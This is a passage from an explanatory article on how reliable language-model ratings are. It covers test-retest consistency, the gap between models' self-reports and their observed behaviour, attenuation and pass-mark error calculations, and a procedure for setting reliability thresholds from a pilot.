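Repeatability is especially weak evidence when a model describes itself. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about typical chatbot behaviour, such as whether a model gives more background than the user asked for. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, always in a new conversation. Contreras turned the answers into scores for five traits.

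Scores from the first 15 runs had correlations of at least 0.965 with scores from the last 15, which is excellent reliability by any of the usual cut-offs. These scores are averages over many runs and at least ten questions per trait, so a single answer would be less repeatable.

Contreras then sent the models 20 everyday requests, five times each, and had 151 people rate a sample of 300 responses for the same traits. The table gives the correlation across models between self-description and human ratings.

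| Trait | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | −0.21 to 0.46 |
| Deference | −0.10 | −0.54 to 0.23 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.49 to 0.16 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.33 to 0.47 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | −0.18 to 0.70 |
| Average | 0.09 | −0.07 to 0.18 |

The intervals for single traits are wide because there are only 25 models, but the interval for the average rules out even a moderate overall link. Correcting for noise in the human ratings raised the correlation for verbosity to 0.71 but left the correlations for the other four traits between −0.18 and 0.26. Models that described themselves as verbose did not reliably write longer responses (the correlation was 0.12).

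Three model judges also rated the responses. For responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings and at 0.18 with the human ratings. The difference is only just statistically significant, and Contreras treats it as suggestive. But a researcher who checked the questionnaire only against other models would have thought it worked fairly well for this trait.

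The questionnaire's format may explain some of the mismatch. When Contreras measured the same kinds of behaviour with short scenarios instead of agree-or-disagree statements, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the questionnaire. Twenty requests may also be too few to show a model's usual behaviour. Either way, the questionnaire's high repeatability did not show that it could predict what the models would do.

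### Why repeatability still matters

A repeat study is still needed because noise limits how accurate a single score can be. In the counselling study, Claude Opus 4.8 had an ICC of 0.33 for softening sustain talk, so about two thirds of the variance in its single scores was error. Single scores with that much error can't closely follow any standard, even if the model's average judgement is good.

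Repeating the ratings is also cheap, since rating 18 transcripts three times on one scale takes 54 requests and no experts. If the ratings vary too much between repetitions, the investigator can change the prompt or the model before paying anyone for comparison ratings.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly exposes some mistakes. Tan and colleagues tested a method that flags a model's answer as doubtful when its meaning varies between samples. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, the method had an 88% chance of ranking an inconsistent error as more doubtful than a correct answer. For errors that the model repeated across samples, the chance was 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

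Choosing a model only for its consistency would be a mistake. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that, among models with similar scores on medical knowledge, the more self-consistent ones were more vulnerable to known medical mistakes. Consistency there meant applying a concept in the same way across related prompts, not repeating a rating. The link held between models but not within a single model, so other differences between the models may explain it.

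### Evidence to report with a reliability coefficient

The most useful addition is a comparison with trusted ratings of items like those the model will rate. It should include the average difference, which shows whether the model rates too high or too low, and a measure of whether the model ranks the items correctly. If people supplied the trusted ratings, readers also need to know how well those people agreed.

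For choices between categories, the comparison should correct for agreement by chance. Norman and colleagues found that judges that matched human preferences about 85% of the time on one benchmark had a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of only about 0.48. They recommend testing on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers, because a judge's rank can differ between them. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on human preferences but 20th on objectively correct answers.

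It also helps to know which mistakes the model makes. In Zhu's study of science answers, the model's total scores correlated at 0.92 with the correct totals. But it accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. A teacher could not learn from the correlation that the model passes too many answers, or which lines to rewrite.

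Agreement with existing labels can be misleading if a judge gets the right answer for the wrong reason. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that judges with no access to the quality in question reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public data sets. An investigator can check for this problem by changing the items. Swapping the order of two answers should not change which one the judge prefers, while deleting the main argument from a good essay should lower its rating.

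High-stakes tests need more evidence than this. In *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) adapt the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* to exam answers scored by language models. They ask test developers to document how the task and marking scheme relate to the skill being tested, explain their choice of model and prompt, keep comparing the scores with human ratings once the test is in use, and check whether the model scores different groups of test takers fairly. They think language models need more evidence than older scoring software, which combined features chosen by experts, such as grammar and organisation, because it is hard to see how the models arrive at a score.

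*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 healthcare studies that used model judges. Only three tested for position bias, and none tested whether the judges' scores stayed stable over time or whether the scores gave enough weight to serious errors.

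## How to set a threshold for a particular use

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, set thresholds for the consistency of a model's answers before measuring it. The model missed both main thresholds by a wide margin, and Zhu and Zhang later concluded that no model used in this way could have met them. They had set the thresholds without knowing how noisy the model was or how small a difference it had to detect.

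### An audit with thresholds fixed in advance

The project was meant to test whether a language model can predict from a partial solution whether the final answer will be right. GPT-4o mini wrote four step-by-step solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. A second model, Qwen3.7-Plus, then read the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the steps at temperature zero. The score for each solution was the probability this model assigned to the label for "correct".

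Zhu and Zhang preregistered several tests of the scores and repeated a tenth of the measurements. The tests required a median change in score of no more than 0.03 and a median rank correlation of at least 0.90 between the first and second orderings of the four solutions. The scores passed the first test, with a median change of 0.007. But the median rank correlation was 0.40, and 29 of the 31 usable groups of solutions fell below 0.90.

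These results are compatible because the four scores in each group were nearly identical, with the highest and lowest typically 0.011 apart. The two closest scores typically differed by 0.0000000003, and 12 of 32 groups contained exact ties. A change of 0.007 is tiny on a range from 0 to 1, but more than enough to reorder solutions this close. *We need to talk about reliability* (Matheson, 2019) illustrates the same problem with a bathroom scale, which can show that a brick weighs more than a feather, but not how bricks from one factory differ.

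The near-ties came from the choice of problems. GPT-4o mini got 78% of its solutions right, and only 16% of the problems had both right and wrong solutions, so there was little to rank in the rest. The rank correlation was zero when the model saw a quarter of each solution, before the solutions had diverged. It peaked at 0.77 when the model saw half, and was zero again when the model could see the final answers. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that they created this situation, and that a judge comparing clearly different answers might not have the same trouble.

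They also simulated whether more sampling would have helped. Each simulated score was the average of between 8 and 500 separate yes-or-no answers, which would have taken up to 748,000 requests. They ran 500 simulations for each of seven sample sizes, and the rankings never met the threshold. The median correlation was 0.33 with 8 answers and only 0.57 with 500. Averaging reduces noise but doesn't widen the gaps between solutions, and it can't put two exactly tied solutions in a repeatable order.

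### One set of replays, three levels of agreement

In a second campaign, the model ranked ten solutions in a single reply. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 identical requests again at least 24 hours later and required 99% of the rankings to be exactly the same.

| What has to match the next day | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The whole ranking of ten | 78% |
| The top choice | 95% |
| The order of each pair | 98.6% |

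A ranking of ten solutions contains 45 pairs, and a single swap changes the ranking. In half of the 22 rankings that changed, only two neighbours had swapped places. Someone who only wants the best solution can ignore most of these swaps, so the 95% is the relevant figure. Zhu and Zhang recommend choosing in advance the measure that matches the intended conclusion. They had chosen the whole ranking, so they reported a failure, although the model would have looked nearly stable on the other two figures.

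To test their initial suspicion that something had changed overnight, they sent the same 100 requests five times on each of two days. Median agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days. Over five more days, the figures were 81.5% and 81.0%. One of those five days was less stable than the others, but they could not have identified it from anything they had recorded beforehand.

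Other providers did no better. Agreement within a day was 87.9% for a DeepSeek model, 85.0% for GPT-4.1, 77.5% for Qwen and 74.0% for a Mistral model, all below 99%. Each provider ran a different model, so these figures don't show which company has the steadier servers. A model on a private server reached 98.7% with routines designed to remove the effect of batch size, but agreement fell to 89% when the server was busy with other requests. Both private-server figures leave out malformed replies.

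Combining several replies could make the full ranking usable. In another simulation, Zhu and Zhang added up each solution's ranks over several requests and compared two of these combined rankings. The two were identical 94% of the time with three requests each, 98% with five and 99.9% with nine. The simulation assumes that the model has a stable underlying order and that single replies differ from it by small swaps. Its results would be too optimistic for solutions that are truly tied, like many of those in the first campaign.

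### Thresholds for research

Researchers who study machine ratings often take a threshold from convention. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), for instance, bases its reliability threshold on "established conventions" and treats a low value as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. Zhu, in the study of science answers described earlier, objects that the same judge can fall on either side of the 0.7 threshold, depending on how much the rated samples vary. Lee and Harris recommend asking how much error people can tolerate in the decisions they need to make, rather than requiring one level everywhere. That question goes back to the measurement theorist Michael Kane.

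For a researcher looking for relationships, the main cost of random error is that it weakens them. The formula given earlier for this effect, called the attenuation formula, becomes simpler if only the ratings contain error:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

The table applies the formula to a true correlation of 0.50. The last column gives the number of essays a researcher needs for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the 5% significance level.

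| Reliability of the ratings | Expected correlation | Essays needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 61 |
| 0.70 | 0.42 | 43 |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 37 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 33 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 29 |

Raising reliability from 0.80 to 0.90 reduces the number of essays needed by four. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, argues that the formula doesn't justify a minimum of 0.80, because a larger sample can make up for any reliability above zero. In one example, detecting a large difference between two groups takes 42 people with a perfectly reliable measure and 388 with a reliability of 0.10. If the reliability is known, the researcher can also correct the result by dividing it by √reliability. This removes the average understatement but adds no information, because it widens the confidence interval by the same factor.

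A minimum does follow if the observed relationship itself has to be strong. The attenuation formula can be turned round:

reliability needed = (observed correlation needed / true correlation)²

Suppose a company promises that a model's ratings will correlate at 0.80 with a trusted standard. Even if the model's true scores matched the standard perfectly, the ratings would need a reliability of at least 0.64. Lin gives the same calculation in the other direction: a measure with a reliability of 0.40 can't be expected to correlate above 0.63 with anything.

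The same formula works for differences between groups, measured in standard deviations. According to *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, a test has to show a difference of at least 1.66 standard deviations between patients and healthy people to identify 80% of each group correctly. If the true difference is 2.0, the test needs a reliability of (1.66 / 2.0)², or 0.69, and if it is 1.8, the test needs 0.85. If it is 1.6, even a perfectly reliable test would fall short. This calculation uses the reliability within each group, because a coefficient for the two groups together would count the difference between them as true variance.

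### Balancing runs against items

Ellis derives a threshold from the budget. He considers a researcher who compares group averages and can spend money either on more participants or on measuring each one more thoroughly. The budget is best divided when reliability equals one minus the share of the cost spent on measurement. If a test takes ten minutes of a one-hour experiment, measurement is 17% of the cost and the threshold is 0.83.

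For machine ratings, his result gives the best number of runs per essay:

runs = √((1 − r) / r × cost of obtaining an essay / cost of one run)

Here r is the reliability of a single run. Suppose r is 0.60, a run costs 2 cents, and the researcher pays students $2 for each essay. The formula gives 8.2, so about eight runs, and by the Spearman-Brown formula their average has a reliability of 0.92. If the essays come from an archive at 5 cents each, the formula gives 1.3, so the researcher should rate each essay once, at a reliability of 0.60, and spend the rest on more essays. The model is equally consistent in both studies, and the targets differ only because the essays' prices differ.

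This assumes that more essays are available, that the researcher only wants to detect a difference between averages, and that the errors in different runs are independent.

### When noise is not the only problem

The attenuation formula assumes that the errors are unrelated to whatever else the researcher is studying. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a case where they are related. A researcher compares two political groups using a model in place of human participants, and the model's answers are slightly too high for one group and too low for the other by the same amount. The average error is zero, but the difference between the groups is wrong. Similarly, if a model rated one school's essays 0.1 points too high and another's 0.1 too low, it would add 0.2 points to the gap between the schools, and raising the reliability wouldn't remove that error.

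Shared errors also affect attempts to correct for noise. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) used two Anthropic models, Haiku and Sonnet, to score occupations for an analysis of wages. In a regression, noise in the scores multiplies the slope by their reliability, not by its square root. The disagreement between the two models implied a reliability of 0.88, and correcting for it would raise the slope from 0.080 to 0.091. A fuller correction, which used each model's scores to remove noise from the other's, gave 0.100.

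The estimated noise explains only about half of the rise, although the paper treats these two results as a match. Both methods assume that the models' errors are unrelated. If Haiku and Sonnet misrate the same occupations, both methods count the shared errors as real differences, and some of the attenuation remains.

### The chance of choosing the wrong item

Someone who picks the better of two essays needs to know how often noise will reverse them. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance is:

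chance of a wrong order = Φ(−gap / (√2 × standard error))

The gap is the difference between the two essays' true scores, and the standard error is that of one essay's rating. Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the value in brackets. If the standard error and the gap are both 0.3, that value is −0.71 and the chance of ranking the essays in the wrong order is 24%. Averaging four runs per essay halves the standard error to 0.15 and lowers the chance to 8%.

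| True gap between the essays | One run | Average of 4 runs | Average of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 41% | 32% | 17% |
| 0.3 points | 24% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 0.6 points | 8% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |

To find the number of runs for a chosen risk, the investigator can use:

runs = 2 × (z × standard error / gap)²

For a 5% risk, z is 1.645, so a gap of 0.3 points requires six runs and a gap of 0.1 requires 49. If a difference of 0.1 points doesn't matter, the two essays can be ranked equal, and the model needs to be consistent only about larger gaps.

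The reliability coefficient needed to meet this requirement depends on how much the essays' true scores vary. To keep the risk at 5% for a gap of 0.3, the final ratings need a standard error of about 0.13. That corresponds to a reliability of 0.96 if the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, and 0.98 if they have a standard deviation of 1.0. A cut-off of 0.90 would be too low in both cases.

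The formula uses the gap between the model's own average ratings, which may not match real differences in quality. Zhu and Zhang tested this by building solutions with arithmetic errors of known size. Their model ranked the correct solution above an incorrect one in 79% of comparisons when the error was between 0.1% and 1% of the answer, and in 99% when it was between 10% and 100%. But this rise came mostly from differences in the mix of error types at each size. For four of the five types, larger errors were no easier to detect than smaller ones. For large errors of one type, the model ranked the correct solution higher only a third of the time, which is worse than guessing.

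The formula also needs care when a language model compares two items instead of rating each one. The standard statistical model for such comparisons predicts that contradictions become rarer as items get further apart in rank. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that language models did not follow this pattern on any of its four data sets, so an investigator shouldn't assume that comparisons between distant items are less prone to contradictions. The paper recommends starting with a small tournament in which every item meets every other, and counting the contradictions. It also found that the most repeatable model was not the one with the fewest contradictions within a run, so a pilot should check both repeatability and contradictions.

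Changed verdicts can also affect the ranking of whole models. Yagubyan expects 13.6 verdicts to change in a new run of a 100-question benchmark, calls this number the "noise budget", and argues that it can reverse neighbouring models up to ten points apart. A reversal at ten points is possible but unlikely, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. If verdicts on different questions vary independently, a model's total has a standard deviation of at most 3.4 points. Two separately scored models with a true gap of ten points would then swap places in no more than about 2% of runs, compared with up to 27% for a gap of three points.

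### Thresholds near a pass mark

A pass mark divides items into two groups, so a rating error matters only if it puts an item in the wrong group. If errors are normally distributed around zero, the chance of that is Φ(−d / SE), where d is the distance between the item's true score and the pass mark, SE is the standard error of the rating, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

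| Distance from the pass mark | One run (standard error 0.3) | Average of 4 runs (0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 points | 37% | 25% |
| 0.25 points | 20% | 5% |
| 0.5 points | 5% | Under 0.1% |

A reliability requirement has to specify a distance from the pass mark, because no level of reliability helps an essay whose true score is exactly at the mark. For example, a school might decide that an essay whose true score is half a point above the mark should fail no more than 5% of the time. The standard error then has to be at most 0.5 / 1.645, or 0.30, which a single run achieves. Giving the same protection to an essay a quarter of a point above the mark requires a standard error of 0.15, which means averaging four runs.

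The relevant standard error is the one for essays rated near the pass mark. Lee and Harris point out that large errors far from the mark may not matter, since an essay that deserves a 1 will fail whether the model gives it a 1 or a 2. To estimate the standard error, the investigator can calculate the variance between runs for each pilot essay whose average rating is close to the mark, then take the square root of the average variance. With 30 essays and four runs, the estimate is usually within about 15% of the true value. If the ratings are whole numbers, it is simpler to count how often each essay switches between passing and failing.

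A noticeable number of results can change between runs even when the coefficient is high. The model in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* had an intraclass correlation of 0.99, but 23 of the 435 geometry exams (5.3%) passed in some of its four runs and failed in others. Their scores averaged 19.88 out of 40, just below the pass mark of 20.

An investigator could have predicted a number of this size from two facts about the exams:

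share of results that change between two runs ≈ share of items per point near the mark × average difference between runs

The average difference between two runs was 0.58 points. If the model's scores were spread like the human graders' scores, about 4.2% of the exams would fall in each one-point band near the mark. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, or about 11 exams that cross the mark between any two runs. Over four runs, the same calculation gives about 19, close to the actual 23.

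Instead of grading every exam more times, the university could have a person grade the close cases. The standard error was about half a point, so a band of one point on each side of the mark would catch most exams whose result depends on the run. By the same estimate, that is about 37 exams out of 435. But this band only accounts for the model's inconsistency between runs. Across the four subjects in the study, the model's scores differed from human scores by an average of 4.7% to 7.1% of the scale, or 1.9 to 2.8 points on a 40-point exam. A university that wants to match its human graders would need a wider band.

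Differences in strictness can matter even more at a pass mark. Sunkavalli found two models that correlated equally well with human essay scores but disagreed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Sunkavalli recommends calibrating a model on human-scored essays, and found that using 30 to 100 of them removed most of the error that calibration can remove.

The dependability index for a pass mark is one of the published indices that look like the probability of a correct pass-or-fail decision but measure something else. Zhu compares it with the share of decisions a judge got right on science answers worth up to ten points.

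| Pass mark | Correct decisions | Dependability index | Index for a judge that makes no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 93% | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 90% | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 7 | 92% | 0.61 | 0.67 |

The index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, so it depends heavily on how the answers' scores are spread. A threshold of 0.80 on it would reject a perfect judge. The perfect judge also scores only 0.75 to 0.85 on Livingston–Lewis accuracy, another common index, which treats the ten checklist points as a sample from a larger set and counts the choice of points as error. If the goal is to know how often the judge's decision is right, Zhu recommends comparing its decisions directly with correct labels.

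### From a pilot to a threshold

Zhu and Zhang recommend running a pilot before fixing any threshold, then checking by simulation that the threshold can separate a good instrument from a bad one. They estimate that a pilot of about 1,000 requests, 2% of the nearly 53,000 they made, would have shown that both of their thresholds were unreachable. For most uses of machine ratings, the procedure could look like this:

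1. Write down the decision that depends on the ratings, and choose a measure that matches it. Someone who publishes only a winner should measure how often the top choice changes. A teacher with a pass mark should measure how often essays cross it.
2. Run a pilot on items like those in real use, with the final prompt, model version and settings. Thirty essays and four runs take 120 requests.
3. Calculate the noise and the gaps. The noise is the standard error of a single rating, near the pass mark if there is one. The gaps are the differences between items that will compete with each other, or their distances from the mark. Averages over a few pilot runs still contain noise, so very small gaps are uncertain and the items may really be tied.
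4. Choose the tolerable error by considering what a mistake would cost, not what the pilot happened to find. For example, the school might accept a 5% risk for essays half a point from the mark.
5. Calculate the standard error this requires and the number of runs needed to reach it. If the number is unaffordable, the school can send close cases to people or decide not to use the model for this purpose.
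6. Fix the measure, the threshold, the number of runs and the treatment of failed replies, and then collect ratings on new items. Every valid run has to count, because repeating a request until two answers agree would hide the noise.

A threshold for a coefficient also has to allow for sampling error. Zhu and Zhang suggest that a good instrument should pass at least 90% of the time and a poor one at most 10%. Suppose a true reliability of 0.90 is acceptable and 0.80 is not. If the threshold is set at 0.80, a model whose true reliability is 0.80 will pass about half the time. By Fisher's approximation for two runs, a threshold of 0.86 meets both conditions with 51 or more essays. Thirty essays would be too few, because the acceptable model would pass only 83% of the time and the unacceptable one 17%.

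A model's passing result can stop being valid when the provider changes the model. Sunkavalli found that an upgrade within one family of models shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale, and therefore recommends rescoring a fixed set of essays on a schedule. In that study, rescoring a set of only 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts.

### When a conventional cut-off is good enough

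A conventional cut-off works well when the ratings are used only to study correlations or compare averages in a reasonably large sample. At a reliability of 0.80, a correlation keeps 89% of its true size, and adding more essays can usually make up for the loss. For these uses, choosing 0.75 or 0.80 makes little difference.

It is also good enough for a first look at several prompts or models, if the investigator will test the chosen one properly on new items. The same is true when mistakes are easy to reverse. If a company's staff read every customer comment and use ratings only to decide the order, an error just delays a comment. In each case, the coefficient should come from items about as varied as the real ones and apply to the number of runs that people will use.

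For an important decision about one person, even Nunnally's 0.90 is only a starting point, because the reliability needed also depends on how close that person is to the pass mark. The same is true of a choice between close competitors. A small pilot takes little effort compared with the harm a wrong decision of this kind can do, so there is rarely a good reason to rely on convention instead.
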